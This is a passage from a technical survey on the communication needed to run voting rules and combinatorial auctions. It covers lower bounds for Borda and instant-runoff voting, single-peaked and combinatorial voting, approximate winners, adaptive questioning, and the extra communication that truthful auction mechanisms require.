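Under the Borda rule, n voters choosing among m alternatives must send at least (n/2) log₂(m!) bits in the worst case, which is half of what complete rankings take. With 1,000 voters and 20 alternatives, they must send at least 30,500 bits, compared with 61,000 for complete rankings.

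Borda is still easy to run by some standards. An alternative's Borda score depends only on the share of voters who prefer it to each of its rivals. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) uses this fact to study voters who see only part of the list. An organiser can estimate those shares by asking different people about different pairs. The same method doesn't work for plurality. For example, in one electorate, half the voters rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A. In another, half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. B has no first choices in the first electorate and half of them in the second, but one comparison per person cannot distinguish the two because every pair splits evenly in both.

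Ranking voting rules by the storage they need gives yet another order. *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Xia and Conitzer, 2010) studies the number of bits needed to summarise the votes already cast so that the winner can be worked out once the rest arrive, which is called compilation complexity. For Borda, a running total for each alternative is enough.

### Twenty-one years of instant-runoff voting

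Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, moves that candidate's ballots to their next surviving choice, and repeats this until someone has a majority. Australia and Ireland, among other countries, use it in large elections. Voters there rank the candidates in advance, but much of what they write is never used in the count.

Conitzer and Sandholm gave a protocol that collects only the information the count needs. Each voter first names a favourite. When a candidate is eliminated, the organiser asks only that candidate's supporters to name their favourite among the remaining candidates.

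The savings are large because few people support the candidate in last place. With 20 candidates, that candidate has at most a twentieth of the voters, since the smallest share can't exceed the average. After the next elimination, at most a nineteenth have to answer again, then an eighteenth, and so on. Together with everyone's first answer, these fractions add up to at most 3.1 answers per voter on average. That takes fewer than 10 bits, compared with 61 for a full ranking. In general, with m candidates, the fractions add up to roughly the natural logarithm of m, and each answer takes at most log₂ m bits. For n voters, this gives the upper bound of O(n(log m)²).

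The lower bound was only Ω(n log m), the same as for plurality, which left open whether a much better protocol existed. In 2026, de Panafieu and colleagues ruled one out by proving that n(log m)² is the correct growth rate.

The proof starts from an electorate in which every possible ranking has the same number of supporters. The candidates tie in every round, and the tie-breaking rule favours letters early in the alphabet, so the last letter is eliminated first and A eventually wins. The count uses only part of each ballot. With five candidates, a voter who ranks them C, E, D, A, B supports C until C is eliminated, and then A. So does a voter who ranks them C, A, B, D, E. Swapping one of these ballots for the other never changes the result, so the difference between them can't be used to build a fooling set.

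De Panafieu and colleagues therefore replace all ballots that are counted the same way with a single ballot, which ranks late letters as high as possible without changing how it is counted. These high positions have no effect as long as candidates are eliminated in the expected order. If one candidate is eliminated too early, however, ballots start to transfer to a late letter and A loses. The fooling set contains every way of distributing these ballots among the voters.

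With three candidates and six voters, two of the profiles look like this. The ballots list candidates from best to worst.

| Voter | First profile | Second profile | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 5 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 6 | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |

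In the first profile, each candidate has two first choices, and the tie-break eliminates C. One of C's ballots goes to A and the other to B, so A and B have three votes each, and A wins the tie-break. The second profile is the same except that voters 4 and 5 swap ballots, so A wins again. The mixture takes voter 4's ballot from the second profile and all the others from the first. This gives C three first choices, A two and B one. B is eliminated, its ballot goes to C, and C wins by four votes to two.

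A protocol that did not distinguish the first two profiles would also wrongly elect A in the mixture. The six ballots include two identical pairs, so there are 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180 ways to assign them to the voters, who therefore need at least log₂ 180, or about 7.5, bits. The protocol that follows the count takes up to 11.5 bits.

The proof for more candidates changes one voter's ballot in the same way. This leaves some candidate one vote short in a round that should have been a tie, so that candidate drops out too early. All their ballots go to the remaining candidate whose letter comes last in the alphabet, who gains more with each elimination and wins. The fooling set contains enough profiles to require about 0.72n(ln m)² bits when m and n are large, where ln is the natural logarithm.

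The gap between 7.5 and 11.5 bits almost disappears in a large electorate. With three candidates and six million voters, the fooling set gives a lower bound of about 1.92 bits per voter, and the 2005 protocol uses at most 1.92. The protocol is therefore nearly optimal for very large electorates.

However, the construction uses a number of voters divisible by m!, which means at least 3.6 million voters for ten candidates and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. It does not determine exactly how many bits a club of fifty members needs to choose among eight candidates, and de Panafieu and colleagues suggest working out small cases like this one to design better voting platforms. They also show that the growth rate stays the same if the rule fills a fixed number of seats, or if each round eliminates every candidate with a below-average vote.

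The protocol requires voters to stay online or come back when prompted, which De Panafieu and colleagues think is unrealistic for large political elections but may be reasonable for small ones. The usual alternative is for each voter to fill in one ballot listing only their top few candidates, but this may elect someone other than the true winner. In *Single Transferable Vote* (2019), Manel Ayadi and colleagues tested how often such short ballots give the right result. They also found ways to reduce the communication that the interactive protocol needs in practice, though not in the worst case. If each short ballot lists one candidate, a computer can quickly tell whether a given candidate could still win, but with two or more names per ballot the problem is NP-complete.

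### Alternatives on a line

All of these bounds allow voters to rank the alternatives in any order. Some choices, such as tax rates or a library's opening hours, have a natural order that rules out most rankings. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point in that order and, on each side of it, likes alternatives less the further away they are. Someone whose ideal tax rate is 20% prefers 25% to 30%, but may rank 15% above or below 25%.

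Only 2^(m−1) rankings are single-peaked for a given order, so a full ranking of 20 alternatives takes 19 bits instead of 61. Instant-runoff voting also takes fewer bits, because when a voter's candidate drops out, her next choice must be the nearest surviving candidate to the left or right, which she can report with one bit. With 20 candidates, the protocol takes at most 6.4 bits per voter instead of 9.7. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that the growth rate falls to n log m, the same as for plurality.

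Single-peaked preferences save far more bits under Copeland's rule. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median favourite beats every other alternative in a majority vote, so each voter only has to name her favourite. With n voters and m alternatives, this reduces the number of bits needed for Copeland's rule, and for every other Condorcet-consistent rule, from as much as nm log m to n log m.

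The savings in bits come from assuming that one order of the options, known to the organiser in advance, fits every voter. It doesn't fit a voter who wants either a well-funded school or no school and thinks a half-funded one would be the worst outcome. If her first choice drops out, her second choice is at the far end of the order, and she can't express that by answering "left" or "right".

### Voting on several issues at once

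Some elections have very many alternatives because each alternative combines several smaller decisions. If a town must answer p yes-or-no questions together, it has m = 2^p possible outcomes. The 2011 doctoral thesis *Computational Voting Theory* studies this setting under the name combinatorial voting.

| Issues | Combinations | Bits to name a favourite | Bits to rank them all |
|---|---|---|---|
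| 3 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 8,769 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 19.5 million |

With p yes-or-no issues, a plurality vote for one combination of outcomes takes p bits per voter, while a full ranking of the combinations takes about p × 2^p. With 20 issues, nobody could write down a full ranking, and very few people could form one. But plurality needs so few bits partly because it collects so little information about preferences. If 1,000 people choose among a million combinations, almost everyone may name a different one, and a combination with two votes could win.

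The town can instead take a majority vote on each issue, which also takes p bits per voter. This works best if preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's preferred outcome on each issue does not depend on the outcomes of the others. Preferences are often not separable when the issues cost money. Suppose a third of the voters want only a swimming pool, a third want only a library, and a third want both. Each building gets two thirds of the votes, so the town builds both. The two thirds who wanted only one building may consider this the worst outcome because of the taxes.

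Even with separable preferences, voting issue by issue can give a result that most voters dislike. Suppose five people vote on three issues that they all consider equally important. Two of them want "yes" on everything. Each of the other three wants "yes" on just one issue, a different one for each. Every issue passes by three votes to two, but those three voters, a majority, each lose on two of the three issues and would rather have rejected everything. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew attention to such majorities in 1976. The p bits show what each voter wants on every issue, but comparing whole packages requires more information.

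A weaker assumption allows each answer to depend on earlier ones. The town could first decide on the pool, announce the result, and then ask about the library. A voter who wants a library only if there is no pool can now answer accurately. Each voter still sends p bits, but over p rounds.

Voters can avoid the extra rounds by filling in a conditional ballot in advance, such as "library if no pool, otherwise no library." Suppose there are ten yes-or-no issues and each depends on at most two earlier ones. The first issue needs one bit, the second needs up to two, and the remaining eight need up to four each, for a total of at most 35 bits. If every issue may depend on all the earlier ones, the total rises to 1,023 bits. That is still far fewer than the 8,769 bits needed to rank all 1,024 combinations of outcomes, but few voters would complete a ballot that long.

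The same order of issues has to suit every voter, which is restrictive. If one voter's view of the pool depends on the library and another's view of the library depends on the pool, one of them has to guess, whichever vote comes first. Conditional ballots also omit trade-offs: they show that a voter wants the pool and, given the pool, a new car park, but not which she would rather give up. Borda and Copeland need such comparisons, so these ballots don't always give the organiser enough information to run either rule.

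### Settling for nearly the right winner

Another way to save bits is to change the goal. Conitzer and Sandholm suggested that for unimportant decisions, a group might switch to a rule that needs less communication. Service and Adams (2012), in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, thought it more natural to keep the rule the group actually wants and look for an alternative that scores almost as well as the winner. (A group that cares about welfare, and not about any particular rule, has further options.)

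The bounds for exact winners don't exclude this. In the fooling set for Borda above, all the alternatives tie, so an organiser who would accept a close runner-up could pick any of them. Service and Adams needed a collection of profiles in which the winner is far ahead but loses badly once ballots from different profiles are mixed. They proved that such a collection exists by showing that drawing profiles at random produces one with positive probability.

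To guarantee 90% of the winner's score under Borda, their protocol has each voter divide her ranking into 40 equal bands and report which band each alternative is in. The organiser assumes that every alternative is at the top of its band and chooses the one with the highest total. This can misjudge a score by at most about m/40 points per voter. The true winner's score can't be below the average of (m − 1)/2 points per voter, so for large m the error is at most about 5% of the winning score.

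Reporting one of 40 bands takes 6 bits per alternative, however many alternatives there are, so the total grows like nm rather than nm log m. But for 1,000 alternatives, this means 6,000 bits per voter instead of 8,529, a saving of less than a third, and each voter still has to place all 1,000 alternatives. Service and Adams also prove that no protocol can do much better, because guaranteeing any fixed share above about 71% of the winning score takes a number of bits proportional to nm. Lower guarantees mean little under Borda, because an alternative with an average score already has half of the highest possible score.

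Approximation helps even less with Bucklin. Getting within any constant factor of the best score still takes a number of bits proportional to nm, so only much weaker guarantees need fewer bits. For example, with 10,000 alternatives, each voter can list her top 99. If no alternative appears on more than half of the lists, the organiser can choose any alternative and still be within a factor of 100 of the best score, though few voters would accept a random choice on that basis. Sufficiently good approximations for Copeland also take a number of bits proportional to nm.

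### Stopping when the result is clear

A worst-case bound describes the hardest election, but many elections need less communication. If all voters have the same favourite, the organiser can find the Borda winner by asking each of them to name it.

A random sample of ballots can identify the winner of a lopsided election with a small chance of error. The sample size needed depends on the margin of victory, the share of ballots that would have to change to alter the result. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) shows that for every Condorcet-consistent rule, with m alternatives, a margin ε and a fixed chance of error, the sample must grow at least in proportion to (ln m)/ε². Halving the margin quadruples this lower bound, while going from 20 alternatives to 400 only doubles it.

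An organiser who wants certainty can keep asking questions until the winner is beyond doubt. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies organisers who, with each question, ask a voter for her next favourite alternative after those she has already named. It measures their performance by the competitive ratio. For each election, the number of questions the organiser asks is divided by the smallest number that someone who knew all the rankings from the start would need to prove the result. The competitive ratio is the largest such value over all elections.

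For plurality, the best possible ratio is 2. Suppose 1,001 people vote, the first 500 name A and the next 499 name B. After 999 questions, the result is still undecided. If the last two voters also name A, A has 502 supporters. The answers of any 501 of them would have been enough, but the organiser could not have known which voters to ask. For a rule that counts each voter's top two or more choices equally, the best possible ratio is the number of choices it counts.

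Borda is harder to analyse. The natural method is to ask all voters for their first choice, then their second, and so on until the winner is certain. Suppose there are 1,001 voters and 20 alternatives. Half of the first 1,000 voters rank A first and B second, and the other half do the reverse. The last voter ranks A nineteenth and B twentieth, so A wins by one point. After two rounds, only A and B can win, and only the last voter's ranking can decide between them. The method still asks every voter in each round through the nineteenth, for a total of 19,019 questions. Asking only the last voter after the second round would reduce the total to about 2,020.

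Shah and Yu's remedy is to stop asking voters who have already ranked every alternative that can still win. This reduces the ratio for Borda from order m to at most order m^(2/3). Working from an earlier version of their paper, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol then found an algorithm that reduces the ratio to at most order √m. This algorithm sets a high target score and examines only the alternatives that could still reach it. For each one, it questions voters who have not yet ranked that alternative until its score is known or the target is out of reach. If no alternative reaches the target, the algorithm lowers it.

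This algorithm guarantees a ratio of 20√m, where m is the number of alternatives and is at least five. Asking everyone for a full ranking already guarantees a ratio of m, so the new bound improves on this only above 400 alternatives. Nobody knows whether the ratio for Borda has to grow with m. Shah and Yu prove only that it can't be below 3.

For every Condorcet-consistent rule, the ratio between the number of questions an organiser may need and the number needed by someone who already knows the rankings grows in proportion to m, the number of alternatives. The proof uses elections in which the decisive voters are hard to find. Suppose 1,000 people choose among 20 alternatives, and W beats each rival by 501 votes to 499. A group of 497 voters ranks W and C in the last two places, and W beats C only because two of them prefer W. All 497 give the same answers until they reach those places,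 so the organiser may need at least 9,424 questions to find the two. Someone who already knew the rankings could prove the result with 613, mostly by asking W's supporters for their first choice.

This ratio separates Borda from Copeland, which are in the same class when measured in total bits. It measures the extra communication needed when it isn't known which voters to ask, rather than total communication. When even the shortest proof requires nearly complete rankings, the ratio is close to 1, but voters must still report almost all of their preferences.

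Elections like these may be rare. Shah and Yu tested their first method on more than 7,000 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The median ratio was usually close to 2 and did not clearly rise with the number of alternatives, even for Copeland. Dropping voters who had nothing more to contribute saved a noticeable number of questions for Borda, a few for Copeland, and none for rules that count a fixed number of top choices equally.

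These results are good evidence that the worst cases are unusual in ordinary elections. But the tests checked their answers against complete rankings, so they cover only choices for which such rankings exist. That excludes a choice among five thousand proposals, which nobody has ranked in full.

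## Approximate auctions and the cost of honest bidding, 2005–2025

Accepting a fairly good allocation in a combinatorial auction can save far more communication than accepting a near-winner under Borda or Bucklin, which saves voters few bits. From about 2005, computer scientists worked out how much welfare an auction can achieve with polynomial communication for different kinds of valuations. They first assumed that bidders answer every question honestly. Much less is known about auctions in which bidders may lie.

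### Kinds of valuation

All of this research assumes that adding an item to a bundle never makes the bundle worth less. The table gives an example of each class of valuation for two items, A and B.

| Class | Condition | Value of A, B and both |
|---|---|---|
| General | No further condition | 1, 2, 10 |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their separate values | 3, 2, 4 |
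| XOS | The bidder has several lists of item values, and a bundle is worth its highest total on any one list | 3, 2, 4, from the lists (3, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Submodular | An item adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one | 3, 2, 4, since B adds 2 on its own but only 1 to A |
| Single-minded | Only bundles that contain one particular set have any value, and they are all worth the same | 0, 0, 5 |

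The same numbers fit the subadditive, XOS and submodular classes because these classes are identical when there are two items. With three items, they differ. Suppose someone will either go camping, for which a tent and a stove are worth 1 each, or go to a concert, for which a ticket is worth 1. Her valuation is XOS, with one list for each plan. The tent adds nothing if she has only the ticket but adds 1 if she also has the stove, so her valuation is not submodular.

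Some subadditive valuations are not XOS. Suppose any one or two of three items are worth 1 and all three together are worth 2. A list of item values that added up to 2 would have to value some pair at 4/3 or more, but no pair is worth more than 1.

Every gross substitutes valuation is submodular, every submodular valuation is XOS, and every XOS valuation is subadditive. Gross substitutes is the class for which exact efficiency is practical.

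### What honest bidders can achieve

The approximation ratio of a protocol is the greatest possible welfare divided by the welfare that the protocol guarantees, so a protocol with a ratio of 2 guarantees at least half of the maximum welfare. If the protocol makes random choices, the guarantee is for the average welfare over those choices. The table shows the best ratios for polynomial communication, taken from the surveys in Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, and Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2019), *Settling the Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Two Subadditive Buyers*.

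| Valuations | Two bidders | Many bidders |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2 | order √L |
| Subadditive | 2 | 2 |
| XOS | 4/3 | e/(e − 1), about 1.58 |
| Submodular | between 1.06 and 1.31 | between 1.23 and 1.58 |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |

Noam Nisan derived the lower bound for general valuations from set disjointness, in a proof that Roughgarden presents. Suppose the auctioneer publishes a long list of ways to divide the items among n bidders, chosen so that two bidders' shares from different divisions always overlap. Each bidder privately marks some of the divisions and values a bundle at 1 if it contains his whole share from a division he has marked. The best welfare is n if all the bidders have marked the same division. It is 1 if no two have marked the same one, because satisfying any bidder then blocks all the others.

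A protocol that guarantees more than 1/n of the maximum can tell these cases apart, so it solves the n-person disjointness problem. The list of divisions can be exponentially long in L/n², which is too long for polynomial communication even when n is only somewhat smaller than √L. This is why the ratio is of order √L.

Uriel Feige's protocols for subadditive and XOS bidders, first published in 2006, start with a relaxed problem in which the auctioneer can give bidders lotteries over bundles, as long as all the bidders' chances of receiving any one item add up to at most 1. The auctioneer can find the best lotteries with polynomially many demand queries, even though such queries can be a very poor way to find an exactly efficient allocation. Each bidder then draws a bundle from his lottery. If several bidders draw the same item, a further random choice decides who keeps it.

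Suppose two bidders each independently draw the same item with probability 1/2, and a coin toss decides who keeps it if both draw it. A bidder who draws the item then keeps it with probability 3/4. If there are n bidders, each draws the item with probability 1/n, and ties are broken at random, a bidder who draws it keeps it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is also the probability that at least one bidder draws it. As n grows, this falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

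An XOS bidder who keeps each item with probability 63% keeps at least 63% of the bundle's value on average, because he can add up the items' values on a single list. This gives the ratio e/(e − 1). A subadditive bidder may have no such list, so Feige needed a much more sophisticated way of settling conflicts to guarantee half the value.

Submodular valuations are the unsettled case. Feige and Jan Vondrák raised the guaranteed share above 1 − 1/e (about 63%), but by only 0.00001. The best lower bound rules out only shares above about 82%.

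### Two subadditive bidders and the equality problem

An auctioneer with two bidders can give all the items to one of them at random and, without asking either bidder anything, secure at least half of the maximum welfare on average. Ezra and colleagues proved that if the bidders have subadditive valuations, polynomial communication cannot guarantee any larger fixed share. The core of their proof is a reduction from the equality problem, in which two people must determine whether their strings of bits match. The version below uses small numbers.

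The auctioneer publishes a catalogue of ways to split the items into a left side and a right side. For each split, each bidder privately marks one side, which becomes one of his packages. The catalogue is designed so that no nine of a bidder's packages contain all the items between them, whichever sides he marks. He values bundles as follows:

- If he needs at least one package to cover a bundle, it is worth 1. If he needs at least two, it is worth 2, and so on up to 4.
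- If a bundle is worth 1 to 4 by this rule, all the remaining items together are worth 10 minus that value.
- The full set of items is worth 10, and every other bundle is worth 5.

These valuations are subadditive, and a bundle and its complement are always worth 10 in total. If Alice and Bob marked the same sides throughout, their valuations are identical, so every division of the items between them yields a welfare of exactly 10.

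Now suppose they differ on some split, where Alice has marked the left side and Bob the right. Alice values the left side at 1 and therefore the right side at 9, and Bob's values are the reverse. Giving each of them the side they did not mark yields a welfare of 18.

A protocol that guarantees more than 10/18 of the maximum, about 56%, therefore also determines whether all the marks match, which takes at least one bit per split in the worst case. The catalogue can be very long because random splits have the required property. If each item is placed on the left or right by a coin toss, the probability that nine packages all miss a given item is 1/512. With 100,000 items, nine packages almost certainly miss at least one, and the catalogue can contain more than a billion splits. Its maximum length grows exponentially with L. Replacing the 10 in these valuations with a larger number lowers the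 threshold from 56% towards 50%.

This argument works only for deterministic protocols, since shared coin tosses solve the equality problem with about twenty bits. Ezra and colleagues therefore built a harder problem from the same valuations. They proved that even a randomised protocol needs a number of bits exponential in √L to guarantee a share of 1/2 + 6/log₂ L of the maximum. That share is at least 1 when there are 4,096 items or fewer, so the theorem limits only very large auctions. With a million items, the share is about 80%.

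### Adding bidders whose wishes are short

In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues proved that adding single-minded bidders to an auction raises the best possible ratio from 2 to 3 when the other bidders are subadditive, and from e/(e − 1) to 2 when they are XOS. This is surprising because a single-minded bidder can describe her wishes briefly, by naming one set of items and one amount of money. If all the bidders were single-minded, the auctioneer could collect their valuations and work out the best allocation.

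The proof for XOS bidders arranges the items in rows and columns. Each XOS bidder wants items only from his own row, so these bidders never compete with one another. Each also has a long private list of sets of columns and can use items from only one of those sets at a time. Each single-minded bidder wants every item in one column.

In an example with four rows and six columns, there is one XOS bidder for each row and one single-minded bidder for each column. Each XOS bidder's list consists of pairs of columns, and he values each item he can use at 1. Each single-minded bidder values her column at 4/3. Either group alone can contribute at most 8 to welfare. If columns 5 and 6 are a pair on all four lists, the auctioneer can give those columns to the XOS bidders and the other four to the single-minded bidders, for a total of 13⅓. If the XOS bidders use different pairs, they take items from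 more columns, and a column with one item missing is worthless to its single-minded bidder.

With many rows, the difference approaches a factor of 2. Suppose each set on the lists contains a small fraction ε of the columns, and scale welfare so that each group of bidders can get at most 1 on its own. If some set is on every XOS bidder's list, the best total is at least 2 − ε. If no set is on more than one list, the XOS bidders together get at most δ + 3ε from a fraction δ of the columns, and the single-minded bidders get at most 1 − δ from the rest, so the total is at most 1 + 3ε. With a million XOS bidders and ε = 1%, the best total is at least 1.99 in the first case and at most 1.03 in the second. Telling the two cases apart is again the n-person disjointness problem, on exponentially long lists.

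For subadditive bidders, Qiu and colleagues also put a hard allocation problem inside each column. The subadditive bidders can reach a welfare of 2 and the single-minded bidders 1. An auctioneer limited to polynomial communication cannot find the shared columns, and within any column it gets only half of the possible value from the subadditive bidders, so total welfare is about 1 instead of nearly 3.

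A simple protocol achieves the ratio of 3. The auctioneer finds the best allocation among only the bidders with short valuations, runs Feige's protocol on only the subadditive bidders, and chooses whichever result has higher welfare. If the first group receives at least a third of the welfare in the best overall allocation, the first result achieves at least that third. Otherwise the second group receives more than two thirds, and Feige's protocol gives at least half of that, which is more than a third of the total.

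For XOS bidders, the protocol treats everyone with a short valuation as a single bidder in Feige's lotteries. One coin toss decides whether this combined bidder keeps its whole bundle or nothing, because part of a wanted bundle may be worthless without the rest. The XOS bidders have at least a 1/2 chance of keeping each item they draw.

The full increases apply only to very large auctions. The general formula for XOS bidders exceeds the old ratio of 1.58 only when there are more than about 7,000 of them. For small numbers, Qiu and colleagues prove smaller increases. For example, polynomial communication cannot achieve a ratio of 2.06 with three subadditive bidders and enough single-minded ones.

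### Payments that make honesty optimal

Bidders who care about their own profit may lie, and a protocol that works well for honest bidders can then fail. The classic remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the greatest welfare and charges each bidder for the loss that her presence causes the others. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, write bidder i's payment as

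the others' greatest possible welfare without i − the others' welfare in the chosen allocation.

In the earlier example with two radio licences, Alice values the pair at 3 million and Bob values either licence at 2 million. Alice wins both. Without her, Bob would have won a licence worth 2 million to him, so she pays 2 million and makes a profit of 1 million.

A bidder's profit is her value for what she receives minus this payment. It therefore equals everyone's total welfare in the chosen allocation minus the greatest welfare the others could have had without her. She cannot affect the second amount, so her report affects her profit only by changing the allocation. If she reports honestly, the auctioneer maximises the same total that she wants to maximise.

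This reasoning fails if the auctioneer finds only a fairly good allocation. Suppose Alice values item A at 10, item B at 9 and both at 10, while Bob values A at 9 and has no use for B. The auctioneer offers A and then B, each time to whoever reports the greater gain. If Alice is honest, she gets A, and B adds nothing for either of them. Without her, Bob would have had 9, so she pays 9 and makes a profit of 1. If she pretends that A is worth only 8 to her, Bob gets A and she gets B. Bob still gets his 9, so she pays nothing and makes a profit of 9. This lie happens to raise welfare from 10 to 18, but an auctioneer cannot rely on lies to raise welfare.

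VCG therefore needs the exact optimum, and finding it takes exponential communication for every class in the table of ratios except gross substitutes. Even when the optimum is easy to find, the payments can add to the communication, because each bidder's payment depends on the best allocation without that bidder. Lahaie and Parkes measured the communication needed to verify both the allocation and the payments. The payments add nothing when each bidder wants only one item, but verifying them can multiply the communication by roughly the number of bidders when bidders want several units.

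The auctioneer could instead pay each bidder the sum of everyone else's values. This also makes honest bidding optimal, and each bidder has to report only one more number. But with ten bidders and a total welfare of 100 million, the auctioneer would pay out 900 million.

### When honesty costs exponentially more

Honesty can be optimal in two senses. It is an equilibrium if it is each person's best choice as long as the others also follow the protocol, whatever the others' preferences are. It is a dominant strategy if it is each person's best choice however the others behave.

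In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Alice and Bob submit sealed bids, bidding their true values is a dominant strategy. Now suppose Alice announces her bid before Bob makes his. If Bob always bids his true value, Alice still can't do better than bidding hers. But Bob might bid 0 if Alice bids 5 or less, and just below her bid if she bids more. If the object is worth 10 to Alice, she then does better to bid 5 and pay nothing than to bid 10 and pay almost 10. Honest bidding is still an equilibrium, but no longer a dominant strategy.

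*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) compares the communication needed to compute an outcome, to compute it while making honesty an equilibrium, and to compute it while making honesty a dominant strategy. It shows that each task can require exponentially more communication than the one before, even with only two people.

In their first example, Bob holds a string of, say, 1,000 bits and does not care which of 1,001 possible outcomes is chosen. Alice's preferences identify a position i in the string, and she accepts only outcomes i and i + 1. She can have four types of preference for each position, or 4,000 in all, so she can describe hers with 12 bits. Bob then knows which of the two outcomes is right and can announce it with one more bit.

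Payments make this much harder. If bit i is 0, the rule gives outcome i to one type of Alice and i + 1 to another, although both are almost indifferent between the two. The payments for the two outcomes must therefore be almost equal, or one of these types would lie. If bit i is 1, the rule gives these outcomes to two types who both prefer i + 1 by about 2ⁱ, so outcome i must come with an extra payment of about 2ⁱ. These differences add up, so the payments for outcome 1 and outcome 1,001 differ by the sum of 2ⁱ over all positions where Bob's bit is 1, which determines his whole string. For at least one of those two outcomes, the payment must have at least 2⁵⁰⁰ possible values, so the protocol needs at least 500 bits instead of 13.

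No real auction has payments like these. But Shahar Dobzinski and Shiri Ron, who independently found a similar example, also constructed a three-person example that does not need such precise payments. The exponential gap is therefore not just caused by very long numbers.

Rubinstein and colleagues' second example uses the problem that Bob can react to Alice's bid. A protocol can prevent this by having everyone send a single message at the same time, but replacing a conversation with one round of messages can increase the communication exponentially. The increase never needs to be more than exponential, so both gaps are as large as possible.

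In *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, Qiu (2026) found a similar divide in ordinary auctions. For gross substitutes, VCG can achieve full efficiency with polynomial communication and make honesty an equilibrium. Qiu studied deterministic mechanisms that make honesty a dominant strategy, never pay bidders and never leave an honest bidder with a loss. With polynomial communication, their approximation ratio must grow at least as fast as (L/log L)^(1/7). For general valuations, the best ratio is of order L/log L. When there are as many bidders as items, this is little better than selling all the items as one lot.

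### The first limit for three bidders

In Rubinstein and colleagues' examples, the rule is fixed, and the question is how much communication it takes to make people honest under it. An auctioneer who wants only a good share of the possible welfare can choose among many rules, and one of them might be truthful and require little communication. Proving that no such rule exists has been difficult, even when honesty only has to be an equilibrium.

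Sepehr Assadi and colleagues proved the first such result in 2020, for two XOS bidders. With polynomial communication, an auction can secure 75% of the greatest possible welfare if bidders are assumed to be honest, but a truthful mechanism cannot guarantee more than about 74.6%. In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024), Ron, Thomas and colleagues found a larger gap for three bidders who may be subadditive or single-minded. With polynomial communication, an auction can secure half of the greatest possible welfare if incentives are ignored, but a deterministic truthful mechanism cannot guarantee more than about 36.6%.

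The argument uses the prices a bidder faces. In a deterministic truthful mechanism, the other bidders' valuations fix a price for every bundle she could receive, and she gets the bundle she likes best at those prices. The prices can't depend on her own report, because she would then report whatever made them lowest.

Suppose two subadditive bidders could have a welfare of c between them, and a single-minded bidder wants a bundle S at price p. Two things can go wrong:

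- She values S slightly above p and buys it, but the remaining items are almost worthless to the other two. The welfare is about p, although it could have been c.
- She values S slightly below p and does not buy it, but the other two could have had c from the remaining items. The greatest welfare is about c + p. Polynomial communication secures only about c/2 from two subadditive bidders, even if they can have all the items.

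The guaranteed share is therefore at most the smaller of p/c and (c/2)/(c + p). A higher price raises the first fraction and lowers the second, so the best price makes them equal. If x = p/c, they are equal when 2x² + 2x = 1, which gives x = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366.

This is only the idea of the proof, because the bidders could communicate before the auctioneer sets the price. If the subadditive bidders knew S, they could easily say whether the remaining items were worth anything to them. Ron and colleagues therefore construct valuations for which finding a bidder's prices takes exponential communication. They then apply a theorem by Dobzinski that a truthful auction cannot need much less communication than finding one bidder's prices.

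If the auctioneer can assume bidders are honest, she can secure half of the maximum welfare by asking the single-minded bidder what she wants, considering allocations that do and don't grant it, and dividing the other items with Feige's protocol. This works for up to about log L bidders in total, so the gap between auctions that assume honesty and those that must give incentives for it extends to that size. The gap does not extend to auctions with many more bidders, because Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang's ratio of 3 means that the auctioneer cannot then secure more than about a third, even with honest bidders. Since this is below Ron and colleagues' limit of 36.6%, their limit no longer shows that requiring truthfulness reduces the welfare an auction can secure.

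### The gap for larger auctions

The table compares the best ratios achieved so far with many bidders and polynomial communication. For truthful mechanisms, it leaves out constant factors.

| Valuations | Honest bidders | Truthful, deterministic | Truthful, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | √L | L/log L | √L |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(L/log L) | a power of log log L |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(L/log L) | log log L |
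| Submodular | 1.58 | √(L/log L) | log log L |

With 1,024 items, √(L/log L) is about 10 and log log L is about 3.3, using base-2 logarithms. The best deterministic truthful mechanisms guarantee much worse approximations than the protocols for honest bidders, but nobody has proved that this gap is unavoidable. If honesty only has to be an equilibrium, every known limit on deterministic truthful mechanisms also applies to protocols for honest bidders, apart from results for special cases such as Ron and colleagues' result for three bidders.

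The best deterministic mechanisms restrict the possible allocations in advance and then use VCG. For example, an auctioneer could tie 1,000 items into 10 fixed lots. Each bidder reports 1,023 values, one for each combination of lots, and the auctioneer finds the best way to assign the lots. Honest bidding is optimal because the auctioneer chooses the exact best of the allowed allocations. But someone who wants two items from different lots has to win both lots. Frederick Qiu and Matthew Weinberg found better restrictions in 2024, which give the ratios in the table.

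Randomised mechanisms can do better by posting a price for each item. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose their favourite bundle from what is left. A buyer's answer cannot change the prices she faces, so she has no reason to lie. Good prices are hard to find without knowing what the buyers want.

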